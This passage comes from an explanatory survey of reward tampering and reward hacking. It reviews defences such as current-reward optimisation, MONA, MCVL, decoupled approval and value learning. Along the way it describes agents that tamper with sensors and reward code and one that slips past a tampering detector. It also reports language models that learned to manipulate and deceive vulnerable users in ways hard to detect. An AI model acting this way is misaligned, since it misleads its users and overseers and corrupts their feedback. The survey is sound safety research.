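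Each assumption appears in the diagrams as a missing arrow, which makes it easier to notice. For both kinds of current-reward agent, the reward function has to be *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read a robot's code, the robot may have a reason to rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. Rewards must also depend only on the state, not on which reward function is in force. For a TI-considering agent, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may often hold only in part.

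In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested a current-reward agent in a version of Rocks and Diamonds that has more rocks than diamonds. The grid contains words that describe the reward, and the agent can change the reward by pushing these words. A standard agent soon learned to change the reward and collect rocks. The current-reward agent received less reward but was much better at collecting diamonds.

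It learned separate value functions for rocks and diamonds, and used whichever one the words currently specified. This worked because the researchers had told the agent which objects described the reward and how to interpret them. In general, a current-reward agent needs *query access*, meaning that it can use its reward function to score states it has only imagined. The researchers expect query access to be fairly easy to add to most agents that plan with a model, and harder to add to agents that learn without one.

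A designer can also remove tampering paths by making the agent disregard later rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The paper's diagram shows that the agent has no incentive to control anything after the current step.

In one test of MONA, an agent in a gridworld could block a camera and exploit this later. With ordinary training it learned to block the camera and then score twice, whereas with MONA it scored only once, as intended. An agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, which is a form of feedback tampering. Multi-step hacking can also return if the overseer's estimates depend on what happened after the action. MONA may also make an agent less capable, because the agent won't learn a good long-term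 strategy if the overseer can't recognise its value.

### Why the reward function's input needs separate protection

Current-reward optimisation gives the household robot no reason to edit its scoring code, but the robot can still tape over the lens, because its present reward function would give the forged image a high score both now and later. In the diagram, the path runs from the action to the relationship between the room and the image, then to the image, and finally to the reward.

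Everitt and colleagues built this into another version of Rocks and Diamonds. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds that appear in the goal area in the latest observation. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a certain tile, and the fake stays in view wherever the agent goes. The plan with the highest reward is to fill the view with fakes and walk to the goal area.

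An agent that shares its camera with the reward function has some reason not to block it, since the agent also needs the camera to find its way. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can block that camera without losing its own view, so the incentive to tamper is stronger.

One possible solution is to let the reward function read the whole history of actions and observations. If a fixed sequence of actions reliably does the task, a designer can reward only that sequence. In the small grid, the agent would be rewarded only for taking one step up, going right and then stopping. Everitt and colleagues point out that anyone who could write this reward could more easily program the behaviour directly. A practical reward would have to recognise success in histories the designer didn't anticipate.

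Their other solution, which comes from Hibbard, bases reward on the agent's beliefs. This seems to give the agent a reason to edit its beliefs, one of the attacks that Majha and colleagues listed. Everitt and colleagues therefore apply the same principle to the agent's *predictive model*, the part that turns actions and observations into beliefs. The agent scores a plan by the beliefs that its present predictive model would form about the outcome, so replacing that model with one that classifies every room as clean would not raise a plan's score.

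This again makes the agent time-inconsistent, because a reward function that takes beliefs as input depends on how the model stores them. Suppose the robot's model stores a 90% chance of a clean floor as (0.9, 0.1), and the reward function gives more reward when the first number is higher. If further training reverses the order, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9), and the robot now gets more reward for believing that the floor is dirty.

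A TI-considering agent may therefore try to prevent changes to its predictive model, even changes that would make the model more accurate. Alternatively, it could change its reward function to match the new model. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to interfere, but its designers have to keep the reward function and the model consistent.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. If it doesn't, the agent can exploit the error by entering a belief state that the function misinterprets. The agent's observations must also sometimes show whether it has made progress. In the grid with fake diamonds, the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it later, so training a model to predict observations favors keeping track of the real diamonds.

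In principle, a TI-ignoring agent with belief-based rewards has no incentive to tamper with its reward function or that function's inputs. The argument applies even to very capable agents, which is its main advantage over locks and encryption. But it rules out only the incentive to tamper, and the agent will still game a reward function that describes the wrong goal.

### Screening experience before learning from it

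In practice, most agents have no reward function to consult while planning. They receive a numerical reward at each step, and these rewards gradually change their behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues adapted current-reward optimisation to such agents with Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), which treats each new experience as a proposed change to the agent's values.

The agent keeps a buffer of *transitions*, each of which records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. It trains on samples from this buffer. It also learns a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action in a given state, and a value function, which estimates the return that will follow. When the reward in a new transition differs enough from the prediction, the agent checks the transition before learning from it:

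1. It copies its networks and trains the copy on the buffer plus the new transition. This gives one forecast of its future policy, π⁺.
2. It trains another copy for the same number of updates on the buffer alone. This gives a second forecast, π⁰.
3. It simulates both policies and scores them with its present reward model and value function, neither of which changes during the check.
4. If π⁺ scores at least as high as π⁰, it accepts the transition. Otherwise, it discards the transition and resets the environment.

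In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent predicts a reward of −1 for a rock but receives +10. One copy of the agent trains on this transition and learns to flip the switch and push rocks. Another copy trains without it and continues to deliver diamonds. The present reward model still rates rocks at −1, so the first copy's policy scores lower and the agent rejects the transition.

The check needs two forecasts because extra training tends to improve any policy. In early trials, the researchers compared a single forecast with the agent's current policy, and this improvement sometimes hid the effect of the hack. Each forecast also has to cover many updates (7,500 in Rocks and Diamonds) because a single update barely changes the policy. By the time a series of single updates has changed it, the reward model and value function have already learned to favour the hack.

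### What the 2ε guarantee covers

Suppose that the agent's estimate of a policy's return is never more than ε away from the true return under the intended reward. The estimated difference between two policies is then wrong by at most 2ε, which has two consequences:

- The agent rejects any transition that would make the forecast policy worse by more than 2ε.
- The agent never rejects a transition that would make the forecast policy better by more than 2ε.

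In the example with 20 steps left, the intended returns are 15 for delivering the diamond and −12 for flipping the switch. The difference is 27, so the agent is certain to reject the switch if ε is below 13.5.

In more complicated settings the guarantee can be loose. If the simulation lasts n steps, the reward model is wrong by at most ε_R and the value function by at most ε_Q, then

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R+\gamma^{n}\varepsilon_Q$$

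The gridworld experiments used γ = 0.95 and n = 30, with rewards scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A reward-model error of 0.1 then allows ε to reach about 1.6 even if the value function is perfect. Accepting a single transition could lower the return by 3.1, when the largest possible return is 20. Opryshko and colleagues expect the actual loss to be smaller, because both forecasts are scored with the same reward model and value function, so many of the errors should cancel.

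The guarantee applies to one transition at a time, so small losses could add up. More importantly, it assumes that the agent can already estimate the intended return of a policy that hacks. Estimating that return is the hardest part of the problem, and only experiments can show whether an agent can do it.

### Results in seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four gridworlds and three simulated control tasks, with 10 runs of each.

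| Task | Intended behaviour | Available hack |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box up | Repeatedly collect a +5 bonus in a way that moves the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach the goal without crossing a forbidden cell | Cross the cell when no supervisor is there to impose the penalty |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes | Use a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Deliver diamonds | Flip the switch and deliver rocks |
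| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Hold the arm in a particular spot for 15 frames to earn +50 |
| Ant | Make a four-legged robot run forward | Hit the ground hard enough to cause a sensor fault that adds reward |
| HalfCheetah | Make a two-legged robot run forward | Run with its front end so low that a sensor overstates its speed |

Ordinary learners hacked the reward, but in all seven tasks MCVL performed about as well on the intended reward as an agent trained directly on it.

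Much of this success may come from the reward model rather than the check. The researchers also trained agents without the check, using a reward model frozen after the initial training. This crude form of current-reward optimisation matched the agent trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks. In Absent Supervisor, however, the frozen model was inaccurate and 9 of 10 runs did worse than the worst run of the agent trained on the intended reward, a collapse that MCVL avoided.

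The frozen model also failed in Tomato Watering, but that comparison isn't fair. MCVL worked there only because the researchers gave it a simulator that tracked the real tomatoes when it scored the two forecasts. Its need for the simulator fits the theory, since the bucket is input tampering, which present values alone don't protect against. So only one task gives clear evidence that the check itself helps.

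The researchers also examined Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty on unfamiliar behaviour. Using the policy from the initial training as the reference, the researchers looked for a penalty strength that would rank the intended policy above both the reference and the hacking policy. In Rocks and Diamonds, no such strength existed in any of the 10 runs. In Absent Supervisor, one existed in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the form of the penalty and of the policies. This supports the researchers' argument that a penalty strong enough to prevent hacking can also prevent real improvement, although they compared finished policies and did not train new ones with the penalty.

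MCVL takes more computation than ordinary training. Training on the control tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long, even though the agent checked only surprising rewards. Most experiments used the true environment to simulate the two forecasts. A learned simulator worked in Box Moving, the only task where the researchers tried one.

### The need for clean starting data

MCVL protects the values the agent has when the checks begin, so the agent must first learn from data without hacks. In the gridworlds, the researchers provided a version of each environment with the hack removed, such as Rocks and Diamonds without the switch. In the control tasks, they used data from random actions, which were very unlikely to trigger the hack.

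The agent may not need much of this data. In Box Moving, 300 training steps in the safe version were enough to prevent hacking in every run, although most agents had not yet learned the best policy for that version. Without this training, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner.

The data also have to resemble the situations the agent meets later. When the researchers increased the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from 1 to 10, the agent detected hacks less consistently, even though the change was purely visual. Its reward model was inaccurate on the unfamiliar inputs.

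Clean data are easiest to collect when the designer already knows the hack or when the hack is hard to find by accident, and much harder to collect when the ordinary reward is itself faulty. In the boat race where an agent circled to hit the same blocks, the reward for hitting blocks was part of the game from the start. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model trained on that game would learn to reward hitting the blocks, so MCVL would let the agent keep circling.

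## Does rewarding the satisfaction of human preferences remove the problem?

An agent that protects its present values needs good values to start with, and designers can rarely write these down. The household robot's owner may know what she wants but be unable to express it as a formula. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed an agent that starts out uncertain about the right utility function and learns about it from what it observes. This agent treats a reward as evidence about what people want, as it would a remark or a frown, rather than seeking it for its own sake.

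*Value learners & wireheading* describes Dewey's decision rule in words. The agent considers every possible future history h of actions and observations. It weighs how likely h is if it takes action a, and how probable each utility function U would be by the end of h. It then picks the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid a)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

The same essay gives the example of a drone that brings you a sandwich at work or at home. Suppose a delivery to the right place is worth 1, and the drone is 70% confident you want the sandwich at work. Flying straight to your workplace is worth 0.7. If your calendar would show where you want the sandwich and checking it subtracts 0.1, checking first is worth 0.9. The rule therefore gives the drone a reason to learn what you want.

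But suppose the drone can also write in the calendar, and its learning rule treats any entry as proof. The drone can then write "home", fly there and expect a value of 1. A better rule would take into account who wrote the entry, so the forgery would leave the odds at 70 to 30. The agent's incentive to tamper depends on the learning rule, P(U | h), which the designer has to supply.

### Learning from a reward that the agent could forge

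In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) looked for a constraint that lets an agent learn from rewards without gaining from forged ones. The agent in their model takes one action and receives one reward.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| $u^*$ | The true utility function, which the agent doesn't know | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss |
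| $s$ | The state after the action, including the agent's sensors | The board and the reward sensor |
| $\check r=u^*(s)$ | The inner reward, which a person gives after seeing the state | The judge's verdict |
| $d_s$ | The self-delusion function, which converts the inner reward into the observed one | A sensor rewired to report 1 |
| $r=d_s(\check r)$ | The observed reward | The number the agent receives |

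The agent has two sets of beliefs. B covers what will happen: B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r there. C covers what is valuable, starting from a prior C(u) over utility functions. The agent can't see the inner reward, so it treats the observed reward as genuine and rules out every utility function that doesn't assign r to s. The value of an action is

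$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)$$

Rewarding the satisfaction of human preferences doesn't prevent wireheading by itself. Suppose the agent observes reward r in state s and rules out every utility function that doesn't assign r to s. The remaining functions then have an average value of r for s, so the agent maximises observed reward like any other reinforcement learner.

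In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess agent can reach a neutral position or lose. The true utility function, u₁, gives 0 for the neutral position and −1 for losing. An alternative, u₂, gives 0 for the neutral position and +1 for losing. The agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to u₁ and 1/3 to u₂. If it loses and rewires its sensor to report 1, it will conclude that u₂ is correct, because only u₂ gives 1 for a loss. This plan has a value of 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position, so the agent loses on purpose and creates false evidence that losing was the goal.

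Everitt and Hutter therefore allow only *consistency-preserving* actions. For every state s that such an action might produce, and every reward r,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

The reward the agent expects to observe must match what its beliefs about utility imply. After a loss with the rewired sensor, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C assigns it only 1/3, so the constraint forbids the plan. After a loss with an unmodified sensor, both assign it 1/3.

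Under the constraint, the agent's expected belief in each utility function after the reward equals its belief beforehand, and the value of an action reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer enters the calculation. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk, where you learn whether there is any by looking, not by deciding to look. The constraint adapts a principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which examines when an agent would manipulate the process that selects its values.

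Unlike the penalties that Osei and Metoyer used, the constraint doesn't require the designer to know which actions are cheating. It does require that B and C agree whenever the sensor is accurate, that at least one available action satisfies the constraint, and that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it.

The requirement that B and C agree is probably the hardest to meet. Everitt and Hutter suggest working out C from the agent's predictions in a few states where the designer is sure that the sensor is accurate. In a toy model with seven possible rewards, ten utility functions and 20 states, two well-chosen states of this kind were enough. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the maximum reward. Under most settings, only states with an accurate sensor satisfied the constraint on the constrained agent.

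The constraint doesn't exclude every delusion. If u₁ and u₂ were equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would satisfy it, because each reward would still have probability 1/2. Everitt and Hutter say that this swap also satisfies the constraint in the chess example, but by their own definition it fails after a loss, where a reward of 1 has probability 2/3 under B and 1/3 under C.

The model's larger limitation is that its inner reward always equals the true utility of the state. It therefore leaves out people who are mistaken or whose preferences the agent can change. If a robot flatters its owner into giving a high rating, for example, the reward is misleading even though the sensor reports the rating accurately.

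### Assistance games

An *assistance game* is an interactive form of value learning in which a person and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what determines it. The robot treats the person's choices and corrections as evidence about the payoff, and the person can act in ways that help the robot learn. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a formal version in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

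Suppose the household robot finds papers on the study floor. It estimates a 60% chance that the owner wants them thrown away, in which case throwing them away is worth 1, and a 40% chance that she needs them, in which case it is worth −3. Throwing them away without asking has an expected value of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and leaving them is worth 0. If asking subtracts 0.05 and the owner answers truthfully, asking has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, so the robot asks.

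The robot also has a reason to keep the owner's answers reliable, since a forged answer would not help it decide. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) identifies this as a benefit of agents that are uncertain about what their designers want.

One objection is that the robot stops deferring once it has learned enough. If it becomes 99% confident that the owner wants the papers thrown away, acting without asking is worth 0.99 − 0.03 = 0.96, while asking is worth 0.94. A robot with accurate beliefs stops asking only when the answer is no longer worth the interruption, but accurate beliefs require that it began with the right possibilities and understands how the owner's behaviour reflects her wishes. If it misunderstands her, more evidence can make it confidently wrong. Uesato and colleagues note that neural networks also have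 difficulty estimating their own uncertainty, which makes this error harder to avoid.

Another objection is that the robot must find the owner and her preferences in its learned model of the world, much as Hibbard's agent must match a description to part of its model. Labelled examples might help, but they have their own flaw.

Critics also doubt that algorithms based on assistance games can be as capable as competing algorithms, or that learning what one person currently wants would make a very powerful system safe. These are serious doubts about how useful assistance games would be, but they don't show that a robot that models its owner correctly would have a reason to deceive her.

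### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

Abram Demski distinguishes two problems in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. In the *easy problem of wireheading*, an agent that predicts and maximises its reward has an incentive to hack whatever supplies it. The household robot, for example, might edit its scoring code. Judging plans by the agent's current utility function removes this incentive. The *hard problem* arises when that function refers to what a person likes. The designer has to define "how much the human likes the plan", and the agent can usually manipulate whatever satisfies the definition. The robot might, for instance, mislead the person who rates its work.

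Demski explains the flaw in labelled examples with a system that learns what it means to build a bridge. People label scenes, and the system learns to recognise bridge-building in its model of the world instead of in its camera images, so it should not count playing a video of a bridge to its camera as building one. But another hypothesis fits the labels at least as well: that "building a bridge" means being a scene that people recorded and labelled as bridge-building. If the labellers made any mistakes, this hypothesis fits better than the intended one. More labels can't refute it, because it predicts whatever label people give.

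One possible remedy is to ask people about imaginary worlds in which nobody labels anything. A bridge can exist in such a world without being labelled, so the two hypotheses give different answers. However, the system would have to describe the contents of its model in terms people understand, which is itself a difficult problem.

Demski also discusses *approval-directed* agents, which choose each action by how much a person would approve of it and don't plan to increase approval over time. Designers still have to trust the agent's model of what the person would approve of. An agent that judges one action at a time may also struggle to compete with agents that plan ahead.

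### Choosing whom to ask

An agent can influence what it learns without deceiving anyone. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so the banker's reward function, R_B, gives 10 and the doctor's, R_D, gives 1.

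Suppose the child already knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". It asks its mother because her answer leads to a reward of 10. It learns nothing from her and has in effect chosen its own goal.

Now suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking its father. Yet under both R_B and R_D, asking her is 1 worse than asking him. The child accepts this certain loss so that it will be rewarded by the function that is easier to satisfy.

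Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choices can change the reward function it expects to learn. Let ρ be the learning process, which assigns a probability to each reward function R once a history hₙ is complete. The average reward function after that history is

$$e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_{R}P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R$$

The process is *unriggable* if, from any partial history h_m, the expected value

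$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy π. Here ξ is the agent's prior over possible environments. In the example, this sum is R_B if the child asks its mother and R_D if it asks its father, so the process is riggable.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change:

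$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$$

Here μ is a possible environment, and η specifies how likely each reward function is to be the right one in that environment. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

If the child knows that its parents agree, but not which career they favour, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact.

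If the child instead considers all four combinations of answers equally likely, the process is unriggable, because each parent has a 50% chance of saying "banker". But it is still influenceable. When the parents disagree, the child's goal depends on which of them it asks, so no fact about the environment determines the right reward function.

An agent can exploit this gap. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in chess, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse its reward, so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. White and black are still equally likely to be the side whose win earns the reward, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

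Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of the kind the child accepted. They also proved that every unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. But the equivalent process can imply a reward function that neither parent recommended. For the child who considers all four combinations equally likely, the right reward function can be 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D under that process, even when both parents would say "banker".

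### Learning what people would have said

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing the reward on what would have happened without the agent's interference. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a reward function written in an envelope. An agent that must maximise whatever reward function is in the envelope in an hour can write its own. Doing so gains it nothing if it must instead maximise the function that *would have been* there if nobody had switched the agent on.

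In the formal version, the designer chooses a default policy. The agent's goal is the reward function that the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. The agent is free to act differently, but its actions can't change the goal.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a grid of 12 squares. The money is one step north of the start and is worth 10 under R_B. The stethoscope is one step south and is worth 1 under R_D. The father is one step west and the mother is two steps east, and each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. An agent that asks neither parent gives each reward function a probability of one half. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go to the mother, so the right reward function is the one she would name.

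The table gives each agent's expected reward under the mother's answer, once it has learned its best policy:

| What the agent expects | Standard agent | Reward | Counterfactual agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money immediately | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
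| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
| Both agree, on either career | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

When the standard agent knows that both parents will say "doctor", it avoids asking them so that it still counts as uncertain. It then values the money at half of 10, or 4.9 after the penalty for moving. When it knows that its mother will say "banker", it makes a pointless trip to hear her say so.

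The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because the researchers treat the mother's answer as correct and the default policy is to ask her. In practice, designers would have to choose whose answer counts and define "parent" and "asking" in terms the agent can use. The agent would also need a good model of what people would have said.

An uninfluenceable process is also hard to correct. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable. A counterfactual agent might ignore an owner who tells it to be careful after it breaks a vase, because without the agent, the vase would not have broken and she would not have said this. The method also doesn't restrict how an agent gathers information. An agent that can't change the right answer might still pester its owner until she reveals it.

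### Separating the action from the question

Uesato and colleagues use *decoupled approval* to protect feedback without predicting what would have happened under other circumstances. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, called the query. Training then adjusts the policy according to that rating.

Suppose the robot sweeps half the time and otherwise tampers with its rating counter, which adds 10 to the next rating. The owner's real ratings are 1 for sweeping and 0 for tampering. If she rates the action the robot has just taken, sweeping earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the robot learns to tamper. If she instead rates an action chosen independently of what the robot just did, the tampering raises both ratings by an average of 5. Sweeping then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, which preserves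 the real difference of 1.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Write δ(s, k) for the supervisor's approval of query k in state s, and c for the amount that tampering adds. The expected training update is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)]$$

The second term separates into a product because the query is independent of the action that caused the tampering. The last factor of this product is zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1. So tampering has no effect, on average, on what the agent learns.

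Uesato and colleagues tested this in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two movable blocks stores the agent's feedback. The agent has to collect small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door and take a large apple worth 10. It can also push the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return on the task |
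|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, with feedback the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate suggests how often agents disturb them by accident. Most of the improvement came from using approval, which makes the agent judge one action at a time. Agents trained on approval without decoupling tampered when they came across the blocks, but didn't seek them out. Decoupling reduced the rate by another 12 to 14 percentage points.

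The penalty failed even though the detector had caught every case of tampering by a previously unseen agent. During training, the penalised agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

These results assume a supervisor who understands the long-term effects of each action. In the experiment, the supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards. The proof also assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount. If the robot puts its owner in a generous mood and she adds two points to every rating, decoupling cancels the effect, but it doesn't help if the robot persuades her that pushing dirt under the sofa is fine, because only that rating rises.

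### Which self decides?

Persuasion is a further problem because the owner may sincerely approve afterwards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ represents a person's current preferences, beliefs or emotions. The agent's actions can change θ, so the same event may receive a high reward under one value of θ and a low reward under another.

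Suppose the owner likes playing the piano, and the robot has three plans for the next ten years. It can keep the house quiet while she plays, which she would score at 6 a year. It can get her hooked on a trivial video game. Or it can persuade her to study music theory, which she expects to find tedious. By her present preferences, the game and the theory each score 2 a year. After one year, either plan would change her preferences, and by her new preferences that plan would score 9 a year.

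| Whose judgment counts | Quiet house | Video game | Music theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her present self, for all ten years | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Whoever she is in each year | 60 | 83 | 83 |
| Her final self, for all ten years | 60 | 90 | 90 |

If a robot is rewarded for satisfying a person's present preferences, it has no reason to make her easier to please. But it may have a reason to stop her from changing at all, even in ways she would later value. If it is rewarded each year for satisfying the preferences she has that year, it gains by changing her early into someone who is easy to satisfy. Rewarding it according to her final preferences makes that incentive stronger.

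A more cautious robot could reject any plan that one of her selves considers worse than being left alone. If being left alone scores 5 a year, this rules out the game, but also the music theory. The robot could instead use the preferences she would have had without it, as the counterfactual agent does. It would then have to guess what she would have been like after ten years without a robot.

Every self gives the game and the theory the same scores, so no rule based only on these scores can permit one and forbid the other. Anyone who thinks the theory enriches her life while the game exploits her needs a further standard, such as whether she would endorse how her preferences changed.

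*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight notions of alignment and finds a similar trade-off, in which each notion either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. This result doesn't rule out a better notion, but it suggests that "satisfy the person's preferences" is an incomplete goal until someone specifies which preferences count.

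### Training on users' approval

The problem is a practical one for language models, because developers can train them on ratings, such as a thumbs-up, from the same users the models can influence. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings modelled on practical uses. The models reliably learned extreme tactics, including manipulation and deception, to get positive feedback.

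The models learned this even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics. They identified and targeted those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

Training on thumbs-up ratings can favour manipulating a small minority of vulnerable users without teaching the model to manipulate people in general. Suppose an honest answer gets a thumbs-up from 60% of users, while a manipulative answer gets one from 90% of vulnerable users but only 20% of the others. If 2% of users are vulnerable, manipulating everyone lowers the approval rate from 60% to 21.4%, but manipulating only the vulnerable users raises it to 60.6%.

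Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to notice. A developer would see the average approval rate rise by only 0.6 percentage points, and a random sample of 100 conversations would have about a 13% chance of including no vulnerable users. The experiment used simulated users, so it shows that training can produce such a strategy, but not how many real people would be vulnerable to it.

Williams and Carroll also consider two remedies that "may seem promising": further safety training, and using another language model to filter out harmful answers. A filter doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate, because an answer that wins approval and passes the filter still earns the full reward. Uesato's penalised agent exploited the same kind of gap by learning to move the blocks too gradually for the detector to register.

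## What happens when an agent is rewarded for agreeing with its own outputs?

When an agent's own predictions, answers or verdicts determine its reward, there is no human rater for it to mislead. This also saves the cost of collecting correct answers, since a developer with a million maths problems and no answer key can train on them by using the model's own answers as the key. However, the agent can be rewarded for wrong answers if it agrees with itself.

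### Rewarding good predictions

Suppose the household robot predicts each camera image before it arrives, and its reward depends on how accurate its predictions are. The *surprise* of an observation o after a history h is −log p(o | h), where p is the probability the robot gave that observation. With natural logarithms, an image given a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one given 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9.

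If the reward is minus the surprise, the robot does well to drive into a cupboard and stay there. Every image will be black, and it will soon predict them almost perfectly. Critics raised this *dark room* objection against the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose free-energy principle holds that living things act to keep their surprise low in the long run. If that were so, they asked, why don't animals find a dark room and never leave? (Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent in effect does this when it sets its delusion box to show one image forever.)

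Friston and his co-authors reply that surprise depends on a model, and that an animal's model already contains expectations suited to its way of life. An animal that expects to be fed and warm will find starving in the dark very surprising. A designer could do the same for the robot by fixing its expectations at 90% for a clean floor, 9.9% for a dirty one and 0.1% for a black image. The surprise is then 0.11, 2.3 and 6.9, so the robot leaves the cupboard and cleans.

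This answers the objection but changes the reward. An expectation that the robot never revises works as a goal, so the robot now has an ordinary target-state reward, related to the bounded homeostatic kind. The robot gets as much reward for taping a picture of a clean floor over its lens as for cleaning the floor.

If the robot does revise its expectations, the protection wears off. Suppose its initial expectations carry the weight of 1,000 past images, of which 900 showed a clean floor, 99 showed a dirty floor and one was black. If someone shuts the robot in the dark cupboard for 900 images, it will then expect darkness slightly more than a clean floor.

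### Rewarding surprise

Designers more often reward surprise than penalise it. A *curiosity* reward for new experiences may help an agent more quickly find a goal it would rarely reach by moving at random. Reversing the sign of the formula to reward surprise gets the robot out of the cupboard, but the robot can then get stuck in front of a television, because images it can't predict keep earning it reward.

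Suppose the first visit to each room has a surprise of 5, and each later visit has half as much as the one before. The living room also has a television whose remote control picks one of 16 channels at random. Every press has a surprise of log 16, or about 2.8, however long the robot watches. Once the robot has visited each room, a second visit earns only 2.5, so it earns more by staying at the television and pressing the button. This is the *noisy TV* problem. The robot has nothing left to learn about the television, but it is still rewarded because the reward counts random outcomes the same as outcomes the robot hasn't yet learned to predict.

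The noisy TV is a case of gaming, because the camera and the prediction program both work as designed. Hibbard's objection to the knowledge-seeking agent is the tampering version, in which a delusion box supplies the random static.

One remedy is to make the robot predict only the features of the image that its actions influence. It will then ignore leaves blowing outside the window, but not a television with a remote control, because pressing the button changes the picture.

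A better remedy is to reward *learning progress*, the amount by which the robot's prediction error falls. The robot then gets no reward for watching random channels once it knows that they are random. But the designer has to measure the error on the same images before and after learning. Otherwise the robot could watch television, drive into the cupboard and collect a reward for the drop in error from 2.8 to almost nothing. The designer also has to subtract reward when the error rises. If the robot could erase what it knew about the kitchen without losing reward, it could earn the same reward again by relearning it, much as it could spill dirt and pick it up. Ng and colleagues' potential-based formula prevents this if the potential is minus the error.

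### Using the most common answer as the key

For a language model, the outputs that have to agree are usually several answers to one question. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, implement *majority vote* as follows:

1. Sample 16 answers to the question from the model.
2. Treat the most common final answer as the correct one.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each answer that matches it and 0 to the rest.
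4. For the first eight answers, subtract the group's average reward and divide by its standard deviation. The result is each answer's *advantage*.
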